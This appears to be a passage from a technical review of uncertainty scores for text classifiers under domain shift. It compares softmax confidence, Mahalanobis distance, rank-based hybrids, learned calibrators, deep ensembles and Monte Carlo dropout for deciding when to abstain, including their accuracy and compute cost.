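| Spanish, Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.64 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Spanish, news | −1.79 | −1.55 | −1.47 | −0.16 | −3.13 | −2.28 |

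Mahalanobis distance (MD) helps much less than it did in-domain. Rejecting 5% by MD raised F1 by 1.39 points on the English in-domain sentences and by 0.16 on the English Wikipedia ones. At 15%, softmax beats MD everywhere except in Catalan. The hybrid falls between its components in nine of the ten comparisons, so combining them mostly protects against picking the worse one. (Averaging over repeated runs with dropout did better than all three.)

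On the Spanish news sentences, abstaining by distance lowered the classifier's measured performance. Only 19% of the sentences that MD rejected at the 5% rate were errors. The classifier gets about 31% of that test set wrong, so random rejection would have found more errors. But the test set has only 334 sentences, so the 5% rate rejects about 17. At the 15% rate, the change in F1 for MD varied by 8 points between the five trained classifiers, far more than the average loss of 3.13. These results are a good reason not to rely on distance when every input is shifted, but they don't establish that it does harm.

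### Is shift the reason HUQ's gains fade?

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured shift by training a logistic regression to tell each dataset's test texts from its training texts, using ELECTRA's embeddings. They compared its F1 score with the gain from HUQ over the better of its two components, with DDU as the distance score. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation was about −0.8. (The paper prints 0.8 without the sign, but describes high F1 scores going with small gains.)

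They explain the pattern by saying that, under a large shift, most mistakes come from unfamiliar inputs, which a distance score already handles well. If so, distance should beat softmax on the datasets with the most shift. But distance can't have been handling most of the mistakes on Amazon or Twitter, because all three distance scores had a larger (worse) area under the risk-coverage curve than softmax, by 33% to 63% on Amazon, which had the highest F1 score, and by 3% to 20% on Twitter.

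Elsewhere in the same paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that distance does badly on datasets such as Twitter and Amazon because most mistakes there come from ambiguity. This explanation fits the scores much better. It also fits the Twitter test set, which they built from tweets on which annotators disagreed. Those tweets differ from the training data in being harder to label, and a distance score is poorly suited to ranking them.

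The correlation itself is also weaker evidence than it looks. A logistic regression that learns nothing tends to put every text in the larger group. If that group is the training texts, its F1 score for spotting test texts is zero. If it is the test texts, the F1 score can be high. The table compares the reported F1 scores with the result of this constant guess, assuming that the sampling rates in the paper apply to the full datasets:

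| Dataset | Reported F1 | F1 from a constant guess | HUQ's gain with DDU | HUQ's gain with MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| SST-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 0.00 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 20 News Groups | 0.08 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| Twitter | 0.35 | size not given | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.2% | −1.5% |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
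| Amazon | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.4% | −0.6% |

ImplicitHate and Jigsaw have training and test samples of about equal size, so the constant guess for them is "test". On all seven datasets with known sizes, the reported F1 score is within 0.08 of the constant guess's score. The F1 scores may therefore mostly reflect how many texts the researchers sampled for training and testing. AUROC would have avoided this problem, since it doesn't depend on the sizes of the two groups.

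The pattern also depends on the distance score. The rank correlation is −0.8 with DDU, about −0.3 with MD, and about −0.2 with RDE. With eight datasets, the last two are not distinguishable from zero. HUQ's gains may well fade under a uniform shift, as the shift-detector example predicts, but this analysis is not good evidence that they do.

### Training a calibrator on mixed data

Softmax confidence also has a problem with mixed test sets, because the same probability can correspond to different accuracy on in-domain and shifted inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of the questions in each of four other datasets, and 18% in a fifth. When its highest softmax probability was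 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets.

A single softmax threshold would treat two such questions alike, although one answer is almost three times as likely to be wrong as the other. Softmax might still rank the answers well within either group, with the order going wrong only when the groups are mixed.

Their remedy is a *calibrator*, a second model that predicts whether the first one answered correctly. It is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven inputs: the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one other dataset. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a *different* dataset, since an operator can't know in advance which shift will come. The table gives the percentage of questions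 each system could answer at a required accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets:

| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Softmax, with 2,000 shifted questions added to the model's training | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on mixed data | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9 | 66.6 |

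About two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy comes from adding a calibrator, and the rest comes from training it on shifted questions. The calibrator is a kind of hybrid because it combines softmax probabilities with passage length, although it doesn't use embedding distance. Passage length differs a lot between datasets, so it can act as a crude sign of where a question came from. Removing passage length from the calibrator trained on shifted questions reduces the share of questions it answers at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Removing the softmax probabilities instead reduces it to 24.6%.

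Kamath and colleagues also varied the share of shifted questions in the calibrator's training data and the test set together. The calibrator's advantage over softmax was close to zero when all or none of the questions came from SQuAD, and large in between. These results on real data follow the same pattern as the shift-detector table.

The calibrator beat softmax for every pair of datasets, but the gains were larger when the shifted data used for training resembled the shifted data used for testing. For example, when two datasets both used snippets of web pages, training on either one helped on the other. Training on other datasets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

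Later tests are less encouraging. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022), calibrators that used softmax probabilities were slightly better than softmax alone in most cases, but not consistently. A calibrator that predicted correctness from an embedding of the input text was much worse in nearly all cases. The study suggests that the embeddings of correctly and incorrectly handled inputs usually don't differ much. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) varied the percentage of shifted questions and found that better calibration improved abstention even without shifted data to calibrate on.

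Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of a learned hybrid in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, using models that answer questions about pictures. The shifted inputs were adversarial questions, which people had written to be hard for such models. With only 10% of these in the mix and a 1% error limit, the system could answer fewer than 5% of questions using softmax confidence, compared with 25% using a selector trained to predict correctness. But neither adding features from shift detectors nor adding known shifted examples improved on a selector trained on ordinary in-domain data.

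Their own improvement also uses only in-domain data. They split the training set into parts, train a model on all but one part, and record which questions in the remaining part it gets wrong. They repeat this for every part to get realistic errors for the whole training set, then train the selector to predict those errors. This also avoids a problem that hybrids share, which is that the model makes few errors on examples it has memorised.

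The difference from the earlier result probably comes from the kind of shift. A question written to fool a model can look ordinary, so familiarity is a weak signal for it, and it doesn't resemble questions from other shifted datasets. Questions about web snippets and questions about Wikipedia differ more obviously, even in the length of their passages.

### Setting the fusion weight when the shifted share is unknown

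When each outcome has a fixed loss, the ideal rule puts more weight on the density ratio as the share of shifted inputs, $s$, rises. An operator who doesn't know $s$ can still find out how much the choice of fusion weight $w$ (the weight on the confidence rank) matters.

One labelled in-domain set and one labelled shifted set are enough to evaluate every mixture. At a given threshold, let $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{shift}}$ be the coverage on each set, and $G_{\text{in}}$ and $G_{\text{shift}}$ the share of each set that the system answers wrongly. The selective risk on a mixture is then

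$$R_s = \frac{(1-s)\,G_{\text{in}} + s\,G_{\text{shift}}}{(1-s)\,C_{\text{in}} + s\,C_{\text{shift}}}.$$

Suppose the system answers 90% of in-domain inputs and 50% of shifted ones, and that it answers 5% of all in-domain inputs and 20% of all shifted inputs wrongly. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 6.5% when shifted inputs make up $s = 5\%$ of the test set and 9.8% when $s = 20\%$. To compare weights fairly, the operator adjusts the threshold at each $s$ to keep coverage the same, and takes all ranks from one stored reference set.

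The operator can then look for a weight that does reasonably well over the whole plausible range. In the comment example, suppose that a hybrid with $w = 0.5$ catches 45% of in-domain errors and 60% of shifted ones:

| Shifted share | Softmax ($w = 1$) | Distance ($w = 0$) | Hybrid ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 5% | 66 | 43 | 61 |
| 20% | 84 | 112 | 108 |

The hybrid is never the best choice here, but at its worst it catches only 15 fewer errors than the best score, compared with 28 fewer for softmax and 40 fewer for distance. Choosing the hybrid's weight to make this worst-case shortfall as small as possible is called minimising the maximum regret.

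A simpler worst-case rule, choosing the weight that leaves the fewest errors in the worst mixture, works poorly here. The worst mixture is always the one with the most shift, because the classifier makes the most errors there, so the rule would choose distance alone. The system would then catch only 20 of 100 errors if no shifted comments arrived.

All of this depends on having shifted examples that resemble the ones the system will encounter. An operator with several sources of shifted text can leave out each one in turn, tune $w$ on the others and test on the one left out, much as Kamath and colleagues did with their calibrator. An operator with no shifted text can create some by perturbing the training data, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) does to train its selector. That selector is trained to pick inputs on which the model's confidence is accurate, not to find errors,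 but the same perturbations could be used to tune $w$. The paper acknowledges that they won't represent every possible shift.

Unlabelled traffic can narrow the range of $s$. Suppose the operator sets a distance threshold that 5% of held-out in-domain comments exceed, and 14% of live comments exceed it. If a share $d$ of shifted comments exceeds the threshold, then

$$0.14 = 0.05\,(1-s) + d\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{0.09}{d - 0.05}.$$

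If every shifted comment exceeds the threshold, $s$ is 9%, its lowest possible value. If 80% do, it is 12%, and if only 40% do, it is 26%. The traffic alone gives only a lower limit, because shifted comments that look familiar aren't counted. Narasimhan and colleagues get $s$ from an estimated density ratio instead.

Unlabelled inputs can also help decide where to abstain without an estimate of $s$. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) presents an algorithm that takes labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and abstains where the training data have blind spots. If a tenth of the test inputs fall in blind spots and the rest are distributed like the training data, the average loss is at most a tenth of the penalty for abstaining, plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. This guarantee assumes that some classifier in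 the family being considered makes no errors, so it doesn't cover ambiguous comments.

An operator who knows the shifted share still needs to label a sample of live comments to learn how often the classifier is wrong under shift. Those labels may be more useful for training the classifier than for tuning $w$. Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 labelled questions from the dataset they would test on to their question-answering model's training data. With plain softmax confidence, this gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4 (in percent, lower is better). Using the same kind of data to train the calibrator instead gave 17.9.

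## Can a single-pass hybrid replace ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout?

When every test sentence came from a new domain or language, Khallaf and Sharoff got better results by running their classifier 20 times on each sentence and averaging than by using softmax uncertainty, Mahalanobis distance (MD) or a hybrid of the two. A hybrid score needs only one run per input, so it could replace methods that need many if it ranked errors about as well.

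A *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is one of two common ways to get several predictions for one input. An operator trains the same network several times from different random seeds and averages the predictions. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. But an operator who checks a hybrid on five seeds has already trained five networks, so the ensemble may need no extra training.

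*Monte Carlo dropout* gets different predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets random hidden values to zero, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. It is normally off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input repeatedly, which approximates averaging over many plausible sets of weights. This needs no extra training and almost no extra memory, but 20 runs take up to 20 times the computation.

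### Three scores from repeated predictions

Let $p_t(c\mid x)$ be the probability of class $c$ on pass $t$, where a pass is one run with dropout or one network in an ensemble. Let $\bar p(c\mid x)$ be its average over $T$ passes. In their 2025 study of medical texts, Vazhentsev and colleagues compute three scores from these:

$$U_{\text{mean}} = 1-\max_c \bar p(c\mid x), \qquad U_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \big(p_t(c\mid x)-\bar p(c\mid x)\big)^2,$$

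$$U_{\text{MI}} = -\sum_c \bar p(c\mid x)\log \bar p(c\mid x) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_c p_t(c\mid x)\log p_t(c\mid x).$$

The mean-probability score is softmax uncertainty computed after averaging the probabilities across passes. Variance measures how much the passes disagree. *Mutual information*, which several papers call BALD, is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the passes. It is zero when all passes give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are 50–50.

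These scores can behave very differently in the earlier example, where the harmless class is centred at (0, 0) and the toxic class at (6, 0). Suppose five networks differ only in the tilt of the boundary between the classes. Their log-odds of harmless over toxic at the point $(a, b)$ are $4.5 - 1.5a + kb$, where $k$ is −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the network.

| Comment | Softmax, one network | Mean probability | Variance | Mutual information |
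|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), typical | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| (3, 0), halfway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4), unlike either class | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

The mean-probability score still ranks the unfamiliar comment as the safest. Variance and mutual information rank it as the most suspicious, but they treat the halfway comment as perfectly safe because all five networks give it even odds. If the tilts were four times as large, the unfamiliar comment's mean-probability score would rise to 0.22, well above the typical comment's. So averaging can catch unfamiliar inputs, but only if the networks' predictions for them differ enough.

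The mean probability is usually the best of the three for deciding when to abstain, because a 50/50 prediction is wrong half the time whether or not the passes agree on it. Khallaf and Sharoff found that variance and mutual information could do well, but their performance was too inconsistent to rely on.

### What do the extra passes cost?

In their 2023 paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues timed HUQ, their rank-based hybrid of MD and softmax, against an ensemble of five networks. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, timed softmax against a cheap form of Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the times in seconds, along with those of Khallaf and Sharoff:

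| Test | Softmax | Hybrid | Several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUQ, all eight test sets together | 181 | 193 | 906 (5 networks) |
| HUQ, 20 News Groups only | 18.6 | 22.1 | 92.9 (5 networks) |
| Khallaf and Sharoff, one test fold | 1.6 | 5.8 | 21.1 (20 dropout passes) |
| Holm and colleagues, 20 News Groups | 0.013 | not tested | 1.09 (50 dropout passes, last layer) |

The ensemble adds 400% to the inference time because it runs five networks. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that HUQ adds less than 5%, but their timings support this on only four of the eight datasets. Over all eight together, the overhead is nearer 7%. On 20 News Groups it is 19%, probably because MD has to compare each post with 20 class centres, though this amounts to about half a millisecond per post.

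Khallaf and Sharoff's hybrid took 3.6 times as long as softmax. Little of the extra time can come from measuring distance itself, since the Local Outlier Factor, which also compares an input with the training embeddings, took only 1.3 seconds. Their softmax and dropout times imply that each additional pass over a test fold takes about one second. The training set is four times as large as a test fold, so embedding it would take about four seconds, which is almost exactly the extra time for MD. The timing may therefore include embedding the training set, which a deployed system does only once.

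Holm and colleagues ran BERT once per text, saved its output, and repeated only the last layer with dropout. Across five datasets, this took between 12 and about 270 times as long as a single softmax pass. These ratios are misleading because the times evidently leave out BERT itself. One of them is 0.013 seconds for some 4,000 posts, which is too short for BERT to have read them. At ELECTRA's speed in the HUQ tests, reading those posts would take about ten seconds, and 50 last-layer passes would add roughly a tenth to that time. One way of combining the passes, taking the entropy of how often each class came first, was much slower, adding 12 seconds on 20 News Groups and 216 seconds on IMDb film reviews.

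### How do hybrids and multi-pass methods compare in accuracy?

With ELECTRA, HUQ had a lower area under the risk-coverage curve than the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5. The ensemble did better on other datasets, and on ImplicitHate and Amazon it was the only method that clearly beat softmax. HUQ did not improve on its own components on those two, so the ensemble helps in some cases where distance does not.

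This comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. It sets one ensemble against three versions of HUQ, each with a different distance score, which favours the hybrids. But averaging several networks usually makes the predictions themselves more accurate, so if the ensemble's area was computed from its own predictions, part of its lead may come from making fewer errors rather than ranking them better. Fewer errors would still benefit an operator, and a hybrid score can't provide them because it leaves the network's answers unchanged.

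The medical study compared hybrids against Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. The table gives the normalised area (0 for random rejection, 1 for a perfect ordering). The last column shows the best of six hybrids. For medical codes, where one record can have several labels, the area is measured under a curve of F1 scores.

| Task | Part of the curve | Softmax | Dropout, mean | Dropout, variance | Dropout, mutual information | Best hybrid |
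|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | first half | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Hospital mortality | whole | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnoses | first half | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Outpatient diagnoses | whole | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Medical codes | first half | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.34 |
| Medical codes | whole | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.21 | 0.28 |

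On mortality, dropout does better than the hybrid when the system rejects at most half of its inputs, but the hybrid does better over the whole curve. Both gaps are small but probably real, at about three standard errors over five training runs. Over the first half of the curve, the hybrid gains 0.09 over softmax, compared with 0.11 for dropout, without the extra passes.

On outpatient diagnoses, the hybrid leads by 0.03, and variance and mutual information do worse than plain softmax. This fits the toy example, because a choice among 363 diagnoses can produce many cases in which every pass splits its probability among several diagnoses. The researchers trained only one model for this task, so there is no estimate of how much the lead would vary between training runs.

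The results on medical codes are hard to believe. Averaging softmax-like confidence over 20 passes should make it less noisy, but here it makes a useful ranking worse than random. A difference in how the scores handle records with several labels seems a more likely cause than dropout itself. The same study also reports a suspicious normalised area of −0.27 for entropy on mortality, compared with 0.38 for softmax uncertainty. Mortality has only two classes, so the two scores should rank patients identically.

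The study also covers five small datasets on depression and anxiety. Dropout did not score best on any of them, but the differences are well within the noise. For example, on essays by people with and without depression, dropout's mean-probability measure scored 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.28.

Holm and colleagues found little benefit from their low-compute version of dropout. After they removed the 40% most uncertain posts from 20 News Groups, the macro F1 score was 0.974 with softmax, 0.970 with the entropy of the dropout class counts and 0.949 with the mean dropout probability. When they added random noise to the embeddings, softmax became far more overconfident than dropout, but this difference in calibration doesn't show that dropout would rank the errors better.

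Their result shouldn't count against ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work by Shelmanov and colleagues, who found that in Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, dropout beats softmax only when every dropout layer is active.

Khallaf and Sharoff provide the best evidence for running full Monte Carlo dropout. No method clearly won on their in-domain sentences, where averaging over dropout passes clearly beat softmax only in the F1 score after rejecting 5% of the sentences. Under domain and language shift, where distance helped little, the averaged dropout scores held up best. Even when every input is unfamiliar, averaging can still smooth out some of the chance variation in the classifier's probabilities.

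### Generated text

For summarization, Ren and colleagues compared their distance scores with Monte Carlo dropout, which they call an ensemble. They ran one summarizer 5 or 10 times with dropout on and averaged the perplexity of the summaries.

Ten runs raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.774 for separating Newsroom articles from BBC articles, and from 0.851 to 0.956 for SAMSum conversations. On CNN/DailyMail it rose only from 0.424 to 0.497, which is no better than guessing. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) of a single summary scored 0.958 on CNN/DailyMail and at least 0.96 on the other two. More runs wouldn't close the gap with RMD, because going from 5 to 10 never added more than 0.012. Averaging can't help much if the summarizer is confident on nearly every run.

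Embedding distance is clearly better than averaged perplexity at detecting shifted inputs, and it takes far less compute. But Ren and colleagues didn't test whether averaged perplexity is better at choosing which summaries to withhold. It might be, since Zablotskaia and colleagues found that averaging several runs of a summarizer improved abstention.

### Does a hybrid need special training?

Feature collapse can make a single-pass hybrid fail, and Mukhoti and colleagues guard against it with spectral normalization and shortcut connections. *Spectral normalization* limits how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by dividing the layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

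This alone doesn't stop a network from squashing different inputs together. A matrix that stretches one direction by 5 and shrinks another by a factor of 0.1 becomes one with factors of 1 and 0.02, so texts that differ only in the second direction end up even closer. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, solve this problem. If a layer outputs $x + g(x)$, and $g$ multiplies distances by at most $L < 1$, then

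$$(1-L)\,\|x-y\| \;\le\; \|(x+g(x))-(y+g(y))\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|x-y\|.$$

With $L = 0.9$, any two inputs keep at least a tenth of their distance through that layer.

In the HUQ experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one linear layer near the output, so this guarantee doesn't cover the Transformer below it. They used it because their earlier work had found it important for density-based scores on text. But the 2023 paper doesn't compare HUQ with and without spectral normalization, so its contribution is unknown. The medical study doesn't mention it, and its hybrids still did well, which suggests that spectral normalization is useful but not essential.

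Spectral normalization adds no inference time, because the system can store the rescaled weights, but it has to be applied during training. An operator with a finished classifier whose embeddings have collapsed would need to retrain it to use spectral normalization, but could turn on dropout right away.

### Does distance add anything to an ensemble?

None of these studies reports testing an ensemble's averaged confidence with and without a distance score. They compare the two approaches with each other, so their results can't show whether the approaches catch different errors.

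Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report the closest result in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, but they used distance during training instead of as a score. They added a loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, then abstained based on the entropy of the class counts over dropout passes. On 20 News Groups, with 40% of posts rejected, the new loss raised the micro F1 score (here the same as accuracy) from 0.917 to 0.944. Most of that gain was present before any rejection, when the loss raised the score from 0.760 to 0.781. A distance score by itself hardly helped, reaching only 0.800 at the same 40% rejection rate. He and colleagues (2020), whom Vazhentsev and colleagues cite, paired an MD-based score with "self-ensembling", a training method that makes two versions of a model agree rather than averaging over separate networks.

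There is some reason to expect a gain from using distance. In the toy example, the average of five networks remained confident about a comment unlike either class, and on CNN/DailyMail averaging ten runs missed almost all of the shift. Distance detected both the comment and the shift. The gain would probably be smaller than over a single softmax, since the ensemble already catches some of the same inputs.

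The test would take little extra compute for anyone who already runs an ensemble, because each network produces an embedding anyway. The networks' embedding spaces aren't comparable, so the operator would compute a distance rank in each one, average the five ranks, and combine the result with the rank of the mean-probability score. The combination is worth keeping only if it performs better than the ensemble alone.

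### When are the extra passes worth paying for?

Running a classifier the size of BERT can cost less than paying people to review its output. At the speeds measured on 20 News Groups, one network processes a million posts in about 41 minutes, and an ensemble of five takes about 3.4 hours. If a moderator needs ten seconds per post, they could read about 1,000 posts, or 0.1% of the total, in the additional 2.75 hours. If the ensemble spares moderators more than 1,000 posts at the same error rate, it saves more human time than it adds in machine time. The five networks can also run in parallel, so a user needn't wait longer for an answer.

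Five copies of a large language model with 8 billion parameters take about 80 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and each copy has to process every token of the answer. At this scale, a distance score that uses hidden states the model has already computed is much more attractive, provided it works on the task.

The choice of method depends as much on the inputs as on the compute each method needs. Full Monte Carlo dropout is worth trying first when nearly all inputs come from a new domain or language, and an ensemble is worth trying first when embedding distance adds nothing to softmax confidence on validation data. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed, there is only weak evidence that extra forward passes work better than a good hybrid.

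An operator can also run the extra networks on only some inputs. If only the 20% of inputs with hybrid scores closest to the rejection threshold go through the other four networks, the average is 1.8 passes per input instead of 5. Softmax confidence alone would be a poor way to choose these inputs, because it would miss unfamiliar ones on which the first network is confident.
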